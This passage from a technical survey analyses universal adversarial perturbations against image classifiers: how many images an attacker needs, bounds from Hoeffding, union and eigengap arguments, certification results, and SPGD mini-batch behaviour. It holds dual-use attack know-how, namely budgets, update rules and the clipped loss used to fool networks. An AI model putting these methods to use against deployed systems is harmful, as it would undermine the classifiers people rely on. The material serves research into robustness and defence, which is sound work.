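The best score on the batch falls steadily towards 7.33, as it must, and the batch gap halves from one image to two. But the chosen pattern gets worse from one image to two, then improves with all three. Image 1's gradient is so large that it determines the pattern chosen from any pair that includes it. Image 1 is in two of the three pairs but only one of the three single-image batches, so pairs lead to the wrong pattern more often. Images 2 and 3 outweigh image 1 only when all three are in the batch.

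An attacker who sees the batch score fall as images are added therefore can't tell whether the perturbation is improving. The shortfall, the difference between the best possible full-dataset score and the current perturbation's score, needs a separate estimate.

Mak and colleagues estimate an upper bound on a candidate pattern's shortfall. Their method draws a fresh batch, finds the best score possible on it, subtracts the candidate's score on the same batch, and averages the difference over many batches. Apart from sampling error, the average is at least as large as the true shortfall. In the example, the candidate (1, 1) falls short by 1.33, and the method applied to pairs gives 2.67.

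In their tests, on problems such as positioning a fleet of trucks, they used 30 batches. For the perturbations of Khrulkov and Oseledets, 30 batches of 64 images would take about an hour on the graphics processor used in the original experiment. The result would help show whether the batch solution comes close to the full one, which Khrulkov and Oseledets's flat fooling rates left open.

All of these results concern the true maximum on the batch, which neither the power method nor SPGD is guaranteed to find. If the search stops at a poor pattern, the batch score may be lower than the best full-dataset score, and the estimated shortfall may be too small.

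### A guarantee for every pattern at once

One way to cover a fitted perturbation is to demand that the batch be accurate for all patterns simultaneously, including whichever one the optimiser finds. If each of K patterns has at most a probability of 2e^(−2mt²) of being misjudged by t or more, the probability that at least one of them is misjudged is at most K times as large. This is called a union bound. Keeping it below 5 percent requires

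$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln K+\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

The power method's sign patterns have one sign for each of an image's 150,528 values, so K is 2 to the power 150,528 and ln K is about 104,338. For t = 0.1, a gap of ten points in the fooling rate, the formula gives 5.2 million images. If the entries may be any whole number from −10 to 10, it gives about 23 million.

| Images | Margin, one pattern chosen in advance | Margin, best of ten patterns | Margin, any sign pattern |
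|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 points | 22 points | over 100 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.7 | over 100 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | over 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 23 |
| 5,200,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 10 |

Choosing among ten finished candidates widens the error bound very little. An attacker who computes one perturbation for each of ten layers and keeps the one with the highest fooling rate on 50,000 separate images still knows its rate to within 0.8 points. With fewer than about 52,000 images, choosing among all sign patterns widens the bound past 100 points, which makes it uninformative because a fooling rate can't be wrong by more than that.

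In practice, attackers need far fewer training images than the union bound suggests. With 10,000 images, the largest gap that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured under the max-norm budget was 1.9 points, while the bound would allow a gap of 228 points.

The bound is so loose because it covers cases that don't arise. It holds for any classifier and any distribution of images, including a contrived classifier that reacts to each sign pattern in its own way, and it includes patterns that no optimiser would reach. It also counts every pattern as a separate chance of a large gap between the two objectives, although two patterns that differ in a few pixels will fool almost the same images. If the images share the same weaknesses on a given network, there are far fewer ways for a batch to be misleading, but the union bound doesn't reflect this.

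Rademacher complexity is a more refined tool that measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. For universal perturbations, the noise is a coin toss that labels each image in the batch heads or tails. The complexity is high if, for most such labelings, some perturbation fools the images labeled heads and not those labeled tails. A high fooling rate on the batch is then weak evidence of a high rate on the full dataset. If every perturbation fools roughly the same images, the complexity is low and the batch rate is a reliable estimate of the full-dataset rate.

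*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the general inequality. If the loss is the share of images left unfooled, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share exceeds the share on a batch of m images by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m). At 95 percent confidence, the last term alone is 51 percentage points for 64 images and 4 points for 10,000. The inequality therefore leaves a wide margin for a small batch even if the complexity is zero, but it could be useful with thousands of images.

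Yin and colleagues study the case where the classifier is being trained and the attacker tailors a perturbation to each image. They prove that under max-norm attacks, the complexity of certain classifiers must grow with the number of input values. That result doesn't carry over to universal perturbations, where the classifier is fixed and only the perturbation is fitted. Yin and colleagues also note that classical bounds of this type tend to be vacuous for deep networks.

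A simpler remedy is to test the finished perturbation on images that weren't used to choose it. For those images, the perturbation counts as chosen in advance. Computing v from 64 images and testing it on 1,000 new ones gives its fooling rate to within 4.3 points, regardless of how v was optimised.

### What a batch can rule out

A defender wants to know how much damage the worst universal perturbation could do, and it helps that a batch tends to overstate this damage. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the damage using one random batch, without a union bound over perturbations.

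Let v* be the pattern that causes the most errors on the whole population. Nobody knows v*, but it is fixed before anyone draws the batch, so a bound for a single pattern applies to it. Its error rate on the batch is therefore unlikely to be much lower than its error rate on the population. The worst pattern for the batch causes at least as many errors there as v* does. It follows that no pattern's error rate on the population can exceed the worst error rate on the batch by more than a small margin t, except with probability ξ. Zeng and colleagues find t by solving

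$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac{4}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}.$$

For 1,000 images and 90 percent confidence, t is about 3.5 points.

The value used for the batch's worst error rate must be exact or an overestimate. Running an attack isn't enough, because it can miss the worst perturbation and underestimate the rate. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even for one image and a small network. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the network's outputs with lower bounds that are linear in the perturbation v, and use an exact solver to find the v that leaves the fewest images provably classified correctly.

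They applied this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with a perturbation budget of 6 on the 0 to 255 scale. They concluded from 1,000 images, with 90 percent confidence, that the network classifies more than 84.73 percent of digits correctly under any universal perturbation within the budget.

Their results also fit the theory of shrinking optimism. On batches of 100 images, the same network at the same budget averaged 78.7 percent certified accuracy. Adding t back to the 84.73 percent guarantee gives about 88 percent on the 1,000 images. It was harder to damage many images at once with one pattern, although some of the difference may come from which images they drew.

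The bound only limits what the best perturbation can achieve, but an attacker wants to know whether the pattern found on the batch has any effect on other images, and the bound doesn't show that. It also can't yet be obtained for the networks used in most of this research. Zeng and colleagues list ImageNet models as an open problem.

### Bounds on the leading direction

The union bound grows with the number of pixels because it allows for any relation between a pattern and its score. If the score is a sum of squares, as in the three-gradient example, that relation is much more restricted. Let q_i be the loss gradient of image i and let v have length 1 in the 2-norm. Then the mean squared product of v with the gradients is vᵀΣ̂v, where Σ̂ is the average of the matrices q_i q_iᵀ over the batch, so an attacker who estimates this one matrix accurately has accurate scores for every direction.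 The score is highest when v is the leading eigenvector of Σ̂, the direction along which the gradients vary most around zero.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, proved a theorem of this kind in February 2026. Channel decoders are programs that recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal, and the universal perturbation is one small shift added to every received signal. The theorem makes three assumptions about randomly drawn, independent samples:

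- The loss lies between 0 and some limit C.
- No gradient is longer than L in the 2-norm.
- The largest eigenvalue of Σ, the population version of Σ̂, exceeds the second largest by Δ > 0. This difference is the eigengap.

Write d for the number of input values, u for the leading direction of Σ and û for that of the sample. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$|F_b(v)-F(v)|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2m}}\quad\text{for any fixed }v,\qquad \sin\angle(\hat u,u)\le\frac{4\sqrt2\,L^2}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4d/\eta)}{m}} .$$

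The inequality on the left is Hoeffding's. For a fooling rate measured on 64 images, its margin is 18.5 percentage points instead of 17 because half of the permitted failure probability goes to the other inequality. As before, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a v that the attacker fitted to the sample.

The inequality on the right does concern a fitted direction. Its proof first uses a matrix version of Hoeffding's inequality to show that Σ̂ is close to Σ. It then uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which describes how eigenvectors respond to small changes in a matrix, to limit the angle to the size of the error divided by the eigengap.

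The required sample size depends on the number of input values only through a logarithm, so going from a signal of 128 values to an image of 150,528 less than doubles it. But the constants are large. Even when the eigengap equals L², its maximum, an image attacker needs 522 samples at 95 percent confidence before the bound on the sine drops below 1, and about 2,100 to guarantee an angle under 30 degrees. If the eigengap is a tenth of L², that guarantee takes 209,000 samples. With 64 images, the bound on the sine is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the angle.

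The eigengap matters because when the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slight imbalance in the batch can change û a lot. If they are 1.00 and 0.99, for example, û can swing by as much as 90 degrees, from the first eigenvector to the second. The attacker loses almost nothing, because the second direction scores 99 percent as much as the first. In general, the score of û falls short of the best by at most twice the error in the matrix, whatever the eigengap. A large angle between the solutions from two batches therefore doesn't prove that either one is bad.

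Kamath and colleagues had proved a similar result for image classifiers in 2020. They first scale each image's attack direction to length 1, so that an image with a huge gradient doesn't dominate. The number of samples they need grows as r·ln d, where r is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that share the variation. In the same setting, the number required by Lei and colleagues' theorem would grow with r², so the 2020 bound is better when the variation is spread over many directions. However, the 2020 bound leaves its constant unspecified, and Kamath and colleagues say it requires more images than their experiments needed.

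They also connect the direction to the fooling rate. If the largest eigenvalue is λ, a universal perturbation loses at most (1 − λ)/(1 − s²) of the tailored attack's fooling rate when it is allowed to be 1/s times as long as the longest tailored perturbation. The bound holds for any s below √λ, assuming that every sufficiently large push along an image's own attack direction changes its label. With λ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the loss is at most about 13 points for a perturbation twice as long. With λ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of more than 90 points, so it is informative only if one direction accounts for most of the variation.

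### Which assumptions may fail for image classifiers

Cross-entropy loss is unbounded, so it violates the bounded-loss assumption unless the attacker caps the loss. Lei and colleagues use cross-entropy, so the limit C is an added assumption for their decoders too.

The gradient limit L must be at least as large as the loss gradient of every image. The gradient is tiny for an image that the classifier labels with near certainty, but it can be very large for an image near a decision boundary. L² may therefore be many times the average squared gradient. The eigengap Δ can't exceed that average, so L²/Δ may also be large, and the required sample grows with the square of this ratio. Lei and colleagues average the loss over random noise added to the input, which automatically limits the gradient if the loss is bounded. The standard image attacks use the network without this smoothing, so they don't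 have that automatic limit.

The theorem compares directions under a 2-norm budget, but most image attacks use the max norm, where the best pattern for a given gradient depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. If û and u are 30 degrees apart and their entries follow a bell curve, about one in six entries differ in sign. Taking the signs of the leading eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to solve the max-norm problem.

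Finally, the leading direction and the usual universal perturbation solve different problems. The method comes from *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022), where the attacker fixes one direction but may choose its size and sign for each image. Choi and Farnia point out that for an ordinary universal perturbation, the same first-order approximation leads to the average gradient instead.

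The two criteria give different results in the three-gradient example. The pattern (1, −1) has the higher mean square, but its products with the gradients are 2, 3 and −3, so adding it to the third image lowers the loss on that image. An attacker who can flip the pattern's sign for that image raises the loss on all three. If the attacker must add the same pattern to every image, (1, 1) works better because its average product is 2, compared with only 0.67 for (1, −1).

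The average gradient has a simpler bound than the one on the angle. If no gradient is longer than L, the average over m random images typically differs from the true average by at most L/√m in the 2-norm, or L/8 for 64 images, regardless of the number of pixels. The batch gives a reliable direction if the true average gradient is much longer than this bound, which requires the gradients of different images to point partly the same way.

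## Why can a few dozen images be enough?

The bound that covers every possible pattern requires millions of images, yet Khrulkov and Oseledets reached most of their fooling rate with only 16. The usual explanation is that the directions that most disturb a classifier are correlated across images, so a small sample is enough to find the strongest one. Another explanation is that the pattern acts as a strong feature of one class and overrides the image it is added to. The evidence for both dates mostly from 2017 to 2022 and comes from older networks such as CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet.

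### How a small sample can reveal a shared direction

Suppose each image has one attack direction of length 1, with a component c along a direction u that all images share. The rest of it differs from image to image and is random. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we add up the attack directions of m images, the shared parts grow as m, but the random parts grow only as √m because they partly cancel. The cosine of the angle between the sum and u is then about

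$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{c\sqrt m}{\sqrt{c^2m+1-c^2}} ,$$

where 1 means that the sum points exactly along u.

| Images (m) | Cosine if c = 0.3 | Cosine if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

With a component of 0.3, each attack direction only weakly resembles u and is about 73 degrees away from it. Even so, 64 images recover u almost completely, and another thousand add little. With c = 0.1, the result would keep improving well beyond 64 images. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. In this simple model, a fooling rate that levels off after a few dozen images suggests that the attack directions have a fairly strong shared component.

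### The subspace test of 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this sharing in their original paper. They first compared their universal perturbation for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with other patterns of the same size. At a 2-norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85 percent of the validation images, while random patterns fooled it on 10 percent.

Random patterns do badly because they spread their length over all dimensions. Along any one line, a random pattern of length L has a component of only about L/√d, where d is the number of input values. To cross a decision boundary at distance r, it needs a length of about r√d, which is roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images according to the paper. That implies a typical distance of about 52. The best universal perturbation needs only a tenth of the length of a random one. If the boundaries near different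 images had unrelated orientations, it would need a similar length.

The sum of the tailored perturbations for all the training images also fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation, although such a sum should work well in the simple model above. Real tailored perturbations differ in length, and two of them may point in opposite directions and cancel. A singular vector avoids this cancellation because it treats a direction and its opposite alike.

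Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured the correlation directly:

1. For each of n validation images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal, the direction that the boundary faces.
2. They scaled every normal to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix.
3. They computed the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the normals concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

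For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line, so a matrix with those normals as its columns has only one non-zero singular value. The singular values decline slowly when the columns are drawn at random, but CaffeNet's declined quickly, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has.

A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled nearly 38 percent of a separate set of images. That is almost four times the rate for a random vector not restricted to that subspace.

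A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If every normal lay in the 100-dimensional subspace, the random vector's component along a normal would typically be 2,000/√100 = 200, with either sign equally likely. The vector crosses a flat boundary at distance 52 if this component is at least +52, which happens about 40 percent of the time. The agreement may be partly luck, because the same calculation predicts that an unrestricted random vector fools almost no images, and in fact it fools more. Some images must be much closer to a boundary than 52, or their boundaries must not be flat.

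Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that this subspace explains why few images suffice. Their test shows that images share the subspace, but not that a few dozen images are enough to find it. The normals of 64 images span at most 64 dimensions, so the 100 singular vectors must have come from a larger sample. However, an attacker needs only one good direction in the subspace.

### Flat and curved boundaries

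In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked whether correlated normals are enough to explain the effect. They first treated the boundary near each image as flat and set its distance from the image to 1. They proved that if the normals lie in a k-dimensional subspace, there is a vector v of length at most √(ek)/δ (where e ≈ 2.718) such that, for all but a fraction δ of images, either v or −v changes the label.

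The bound grows with k, the dimension of the subspace, instead of the dimension of the image. For deep networks, though, the authors say that k is typically larger than the number of classes. With k = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 260 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 52, the bound is about 13,500, nearly seven times the length of the perturbations that work in practice. A shorter vector may exist, but the flat model doesn't guarantee one, and the authors call the model only a partial explanation.

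In the flat model, the attacker can also choose between v and −v for each image. For a linear classifier with two balanced classes, a single fixed vector can fool only half the images, because it pushes the other half further from the boundary.

They therefore considered boundaries that curve around the image. A step that runs parallel to the nearest stretch of such a boundary will still cross it further along, and so will a step in the opposite direction. Suppose the boundaries near most images curve in this way, with curvature at least κ, along most directions of a common k-dimensional subspace. Then a fixed vector of length at most

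$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

fools nearly all of them, and random vectors from the subspace are likely to work. The proof assumes nothing about the normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks do have such shared directions of curvature.

If they are right, images share something that a gradient alone doesn't show. A small sample could still be enough to find it, but the theorems on how well a batch estimates the leading gradient direction wouldn't apply to it.

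### From shared gradients to a fooling rate

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) used gradients to work out how many images a shared subspace must fool. They consider two classes and a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. For each image with a positive score, let η be the gradient of f scaled to length 1. The matrices ηηᵀ are averaged over these images, and the eigenvalues of the average add up to 1. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, which is the share of the variation in the k leading directions.

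Their theorem on leading gradient directions gives a minimum for the share of images whose gradients have a component of at least α in this subspace:

$$\text{share}\ \ge\ \frac{s-\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha<\sqrt s .$$

The squared length of the component averages s over all images. It is at most 1 for any image and below α² for images that fail the test, so if too many images failed, the average could not reach s. With s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, at least 73 percent of images must pass.

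A second theorem uses this alignment to give a lower bound on the share of images fooled. A step of length ε inside the subspace reduces an aligned image's score f by roughly αε times the length of its gradient. The score therefore reaches zero if the image's margin, f divided by the length of the gradient, is below about αε. Because the gradient can change along the way, the bound starts with only the share of images whose margins are at most αε/2, minus the share that are poorly aligned and the share with very weak gradients. It holds only if the score is smooth enough and the step is small enough.

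Dohmatob and colleagues let the attacker choose a different step within the subspace for each image. Even when k = 1, the attacker can change the perturbation's size and sign from image to image, so the theorem covers a universal direction rather than one fixed perturbation.

It also assumes that the attacker knows the true leading directions. In practice the attacker estimates them from a sample, and the paper states in a remark that it ignores how well the sample's leading eigenvector approximates the true one. With a small batch, that approximation may be poor. The eigengap theorem addresses this under its own assumptions, but its guarantees apply only to samples of far more than 64 images.

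The paper's experiments don't test the step either. They estimate the leading direction from 1,000 examples, which is more than the 784 values in each input. On a small trained network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s, and on two simpler networks with simulated data, the largest eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. The leading eigenvector fooled a rapidly growing share of separate test images as the budget rose.

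### Universal attacks from 64 images

Kamath and colleagues tested small samples. Their method turns any attack on single images into a universal one. It computes an attack direction for each image in the sample, scales it to length 1, stacks the directions into a matrix and returns the leading singular vector. They tried the loss gradient, the signs of the gradient, and DeepFool as sources of directions. For comparison, they ran the 2017 image-by-image algorithm on the same 64 images. The table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set at the largest of the three budgets they list.

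| Network | Gradient | Gradient signs | DeepFool | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 34% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | 38% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | 28% | 24% | 29% | 28% |

This budget is a 2-norm of 64, or 14.2 percent of the average image's norm of 450. At the smallest budget, a norm of 18, all the rates were between 9 and 13 percent.

These norms are hard to compare with those in other papers. Kamath and colleagues say that their pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a 224 by 224 image would then have a norm of at most 388, so there must have been further rescaling. If they used the usual rescaling for these networks, which divides the values by about 0.225, a pattern that changes every value by 10 on the 0 to 255 scale has a norm of about 68. The 38 percent on VGG-19 is then roughly comparable to the 60 percent that Khrulkov and Oseledets reached with 64 images. Kamath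 and colleagues point out that the stronger attack was tuned by searching for the best layer and exponents, while theirs had no such tuning.

More importantly, extra images hardly helped. Samples of 64, 128 and 1,024 images gave similar fooling rates on all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, 100 images did about as well as 500 or 10,000. This result addresses the question more directly than the 2017 subspace test, because the attack uses a single direction computed from the small sample itself. However, similar fooling rates don't prove that the samples gave the same direction.

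The concentration argument is that the average of the images' matrices, and therefore its leading direction, stabilizes as images are added. But the theorem doesn't explain why as few as 64 images would be enough. If the leading direction accounts for a tenth of the variation, as it roughly does in the simple model with c = 0.3, estimating the matrix to within half its largest eigenvalue takes about 480 images multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

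### Perturbations as features of a few classes

A universal perturbation moves most images to a small number of wrong labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one point for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if the perturbation moved most images of class i to label j. The graph had separate pieces, and in each piece nearly all the arrows pointed to the same label. These dominant labels were not set as targets in the algorithm. The researchers suggest that such labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

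Alternatively, the network may process the perturbation itself as an object of the dominant class. The training images would then serve mainly as varied backgrounds. A few dozen could be enough to keep the perturbation from depending on the details of any one image, because most of the perturbation's content would come from the network. In 2024, Kuvshinova and colleagues described this view of universal attacks as a recent trend.

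Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* by comparing logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. They fed VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then correlated the 1,000 logits for the sum with those for each part. A higher correlation suggests that the part contributed more to the network's response.

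A test of this measure used 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, with the two images in each pair added together. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images. In 96 percent of those cases, the label matched that of the image with the higher correlation.

For a perturbation designed to make the network classify images as "sea lion", the logits of the perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the clean image. When random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range (about 25 on the 0–255 scale) was added instead, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that "images behave like noise" to it. Targeted perturbations trained on substitute photographs worked almost as well,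 which fits this conclusion.

For ordinary universal perturbations, which have no target, the perturbation still correlated more with the sum than the image did, but by a smaller margin. A targeted perturbation has to produce a high score for one class on every background, so its dominance is less surprising. The paper's main analysis also uses a single image, with others in a supplement.

Perturbations tailored to one image behaved differently. The network's logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with its logits for the perturbed image, which still largely resembled those for the clean image even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to work only in combination with its image.

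### From 1 image to 256

If tailored and universal perturbations differ in this way, there should be a transition as the number of training images grows. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, looked for one. They used ten broad classes assembled from ImageNet, such as birds, cars and fungi, and a ResNet-18 network. They built artificial training sets as follows:

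1. Pick a target label at random for a group of m images.
2. Compute one perturbation that pushes all m images towards that label.
3. Add it to the images and relabel them with the target, so that a picture of a truck may now carry the label "bird".
4. Keep only the images that the original network now assigns to the target.

Because the targets are random, only the perturbations give any clue to the new labels. Park and colleagues trained a new network on each artificial set and tested it on unperturbed images with their correct labels, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

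| Images per perturbation (m) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The accuracy measures how much the perturbations have in common with real pictures of the target class. At m = 1, a network that has learned "bird" only from faint patterns on unrelated pictures can recognise most real birds, so the patterns must contain cues that also occur in photographs of birds, although people don't notice them. At m = 256, the patterns contain few of these cues.

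This score comes from testing a second network on unperturbed images, so it isn't a fooling rate for the network under attack. A perturbation made from 256 images can fool the original network on many new images even if the second network learns very little from it. Park and colleagues don't report success rates on new images for each value of m. Their appendix plots only the success on the training images during optimisation, for three intermediate values of m. The table can't replace the missing rates, because step 4 removes the failures from every set.

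A perturbation trained on several images seems to differ in kind from one tailored to a single image, rather than splitting the budget among weaker tailored perturbations. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the budget for single images. Accuracy was 76.6 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for pairs of images at the full budget, so a weaker tailored perturbation doesn't behave like one trained on a pair. With very few images, the optimiser can fit the details of each one. As the number grows, it has to find a pattern that works whatever the picture shows.

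The steepest fall comes between 8 and 32 images, with little change afterwards. By this measure, a pattern from 32 images resembles one from 256 much more than one from 8. The fooling rates of Khrulkov and Oseledets levelled off in about the same range, though they used a different attack and a network with 1,000 classes.

The exact figures call for some caution. Differences of a few points may be noise, since accuracy rises from two images to four. The figure for one image is the best result from a search over training settings, whereas the larger groups all used one fixed setting. Larger groups also mean fewer distinct perturbations in the training set, but adding more perturbations raised accuracy only marginally. The variety of the images doesn't explain much either, since perturbations computed from a single class gave 23.9 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for mixed classes.

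The patterns kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Shapes that people can recognise, such as a bird's head, became obvious only with about 64 images or more. When Park and colleagues cut patches out of the finished patterns, the patches with the most recognisable shapes had the highest success rates on their own. This supports the feature explanation. So does a test in which altered copies of a single image produced similar but fainter shapes.

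### Which observations would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict that a few dozen images suffice and that more add little, so plotting the fooling rate against the number of images can't distinguish them. The labels the network gives the perturbed images are more informative. Different images should get different neighbouring labels if the vector only needs to cross nearby boundaries, whereas most should get one of a few dominant labels if the subspace consists of class features. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report how many images their random vector from the leading subspace fooled, but not which labels the network then gave them.

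Another easy test would be to reverse the sign of the perturbation. Near a flat decision boundary, v and −v work equally well on average when the normals point both ways along the same line, and a boundary that curves around the image also helps both. If the feature explanation is right, −v could be much weaker or lead to a different label, because the negative of a bird-like pattern need not contain features the network associates with any class.

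Comparing patterns trained on two batches with no images in common would also help. If both patterns rely on a single shared direction, they should match pixel by pixel. If they rely on a shared feature, they need only have the same dominant label, since a faint bird's head can work in more than one place. The five patterns for GoogLeNet are nearly perpendicular, which rules out a single direction but not a subspace of many useful directions. Park and colleagues doubt that the patterns are really diverse, because repeated runs of their own method gave perturbations that looked alike. Comparing the five patterns' dominant labels would address this, but the 2017 paper doesn't include that comparison.

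Shifting the pattern sideways doesn't clearly show why it works. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations kept part of their effect after a shift, while perturbations tailored to single images fell to chance level beyond eight pixels. They also point out that a shifted photograph is still a natural photograph. A network that responds the same way to a photograph and its shifted copy should therefore be vulnerable to the shifted pattern too, whatever makes the original work.

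The two explanations may describe the same thing. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that classes tend to correspond to specific directions in the space of images, and that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify. The leading subspace would then consist of class features.

Defended networks offer some support for this link. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that tailored perturbations have no shared direction in adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images. According to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), an undefended ImageNet network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, while defended networks gave much more varied wrong labels. Shared directions and dominant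 labels both seem to weaken under adversarial training, although the two papers studied different networks. Repeating the analysis of Jetley and colleagues on a defended network, as the 2018 paper recommends, would test the link directly.

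## How does mini-batch size change the result when batches are redrawn?

When an attack draws a new mini-batch for every update, as SPGD does, the mini-batch size B determines how closely each update follows the average over all m training images. It also determines the number of updates in a given number of passes. Intermediate sizes appear to work best, though the evidence comes mostly from a 2023 paper and older networks. Very small mini-batches do badly at least partly because the standard update keeps only the sign of the gradient. It is less clear why very large ones also do worse.

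### The update and the clipped loss

SPGD starts from v = 0 and repeats one update:

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x\in X_t}\nabla_v\,\ell(x+v),\qquad v\leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\big(v+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\big).$$

Here X_t is the mini-batch for update t, α is the step size, and clip keeps every value between −ε and ε. Liu and colleagues set ε to 10 and α to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a value needs at least ten updates to get from zero to either limit. Each update moves every value by the full step unless it hits a limit, whether its gradient is large or tiny.

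Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the method, compared four update rules on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images, mini-batches of 128 and a budget of 8. After 160 updates, the perturbation trained with plain gradient steps cut the network's accuracy on test images from 95.2 to 42.6 percent, while the one trained with sign steps cut it to 13.8 percent. Momentum and Adam, which also take earlier gradients into account, did about as well as sign steps, at 13.1 and 13.3 percent. All four rules used the same step size, and plain gradient steps are more sensitive to that choice, so tuning might have narrowed the difference.

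The same paper lists convergence guarantees among the method's advantages. Those guarantees apply to updates that follow the gradient itself with a shrinking step size, but the paper's default update uses the gradient's sign.

The loss in the update is a clipped version of cross-entropy:

$$\hat\ell(x+v)=\min\{\ell(x+v),\ \beta\}.$$

The cap β keeps a single image from dominating the average and changes which images most affect the update. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's scores is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the original label, and close to its maximum when that label's probability is near zero. Without a cap, the images that v already fools therefore tend to contribute most to the update. The cap stops an image from contributing to g once its loss exceeds β, until a later update brings the loss back down.

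Shafahi and colleagues tested caps of 3, 9 and 27, and no cap, on the Inception-V3 network, using five random training subsets for each. The attack was stronger with a cap of 9 than with no cap, and Liu and colleagues adopted the same value.

### An unbiased gradient with a biased sign

Every training image is equally likely to be in a mini-batch, so the mini-batch gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the gradient over all m images. The average of its sign, however, generally doesn't equal the sign of the full gradient.

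Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is −0.1 on 90 percent of the images and +2 on the other 10 percent. The mean is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2 = +0.11, so raising the value increases the average loss. But with B = 1, nine updates in ten lower the value, and the average step is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With B = 10, the sum is positive if the mini-batch contains at least one image with a gradient of +2. The chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the average step is about 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30.

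| Mini-batch size B | Rarer images needed for a positive sum | Chance of having too few | Average sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | −0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | +0.30 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.4% | +0.95 |
| 250 | 12 | 0.1% | +0.998 |

Extra updates don't remove this bias. If the gradients stay the same throughout, single-image updates move the value to −10, the wrong end of its range, and it stays there. With B = 10, one step in three still goes the wrong way, but the value ends up, on average, only about one unit below +10, because a weak drift in the right direction is enough over hundreds of updates. The large errors in this example come from mini-batches of six images or fewer, for which the average step has the wrong sign. That threshold depends on how unevenly the images contribute. If the large gradient were +20 and occurred on only 1 percent of images, the average step would have the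 wrong sign up to B = 68.

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives almost the same example for training networks, with gradients of 50 and −1. When a network is trained on a cluster, sending only the sign of each gradient reduces communication, because each computer sends one bit per weight.

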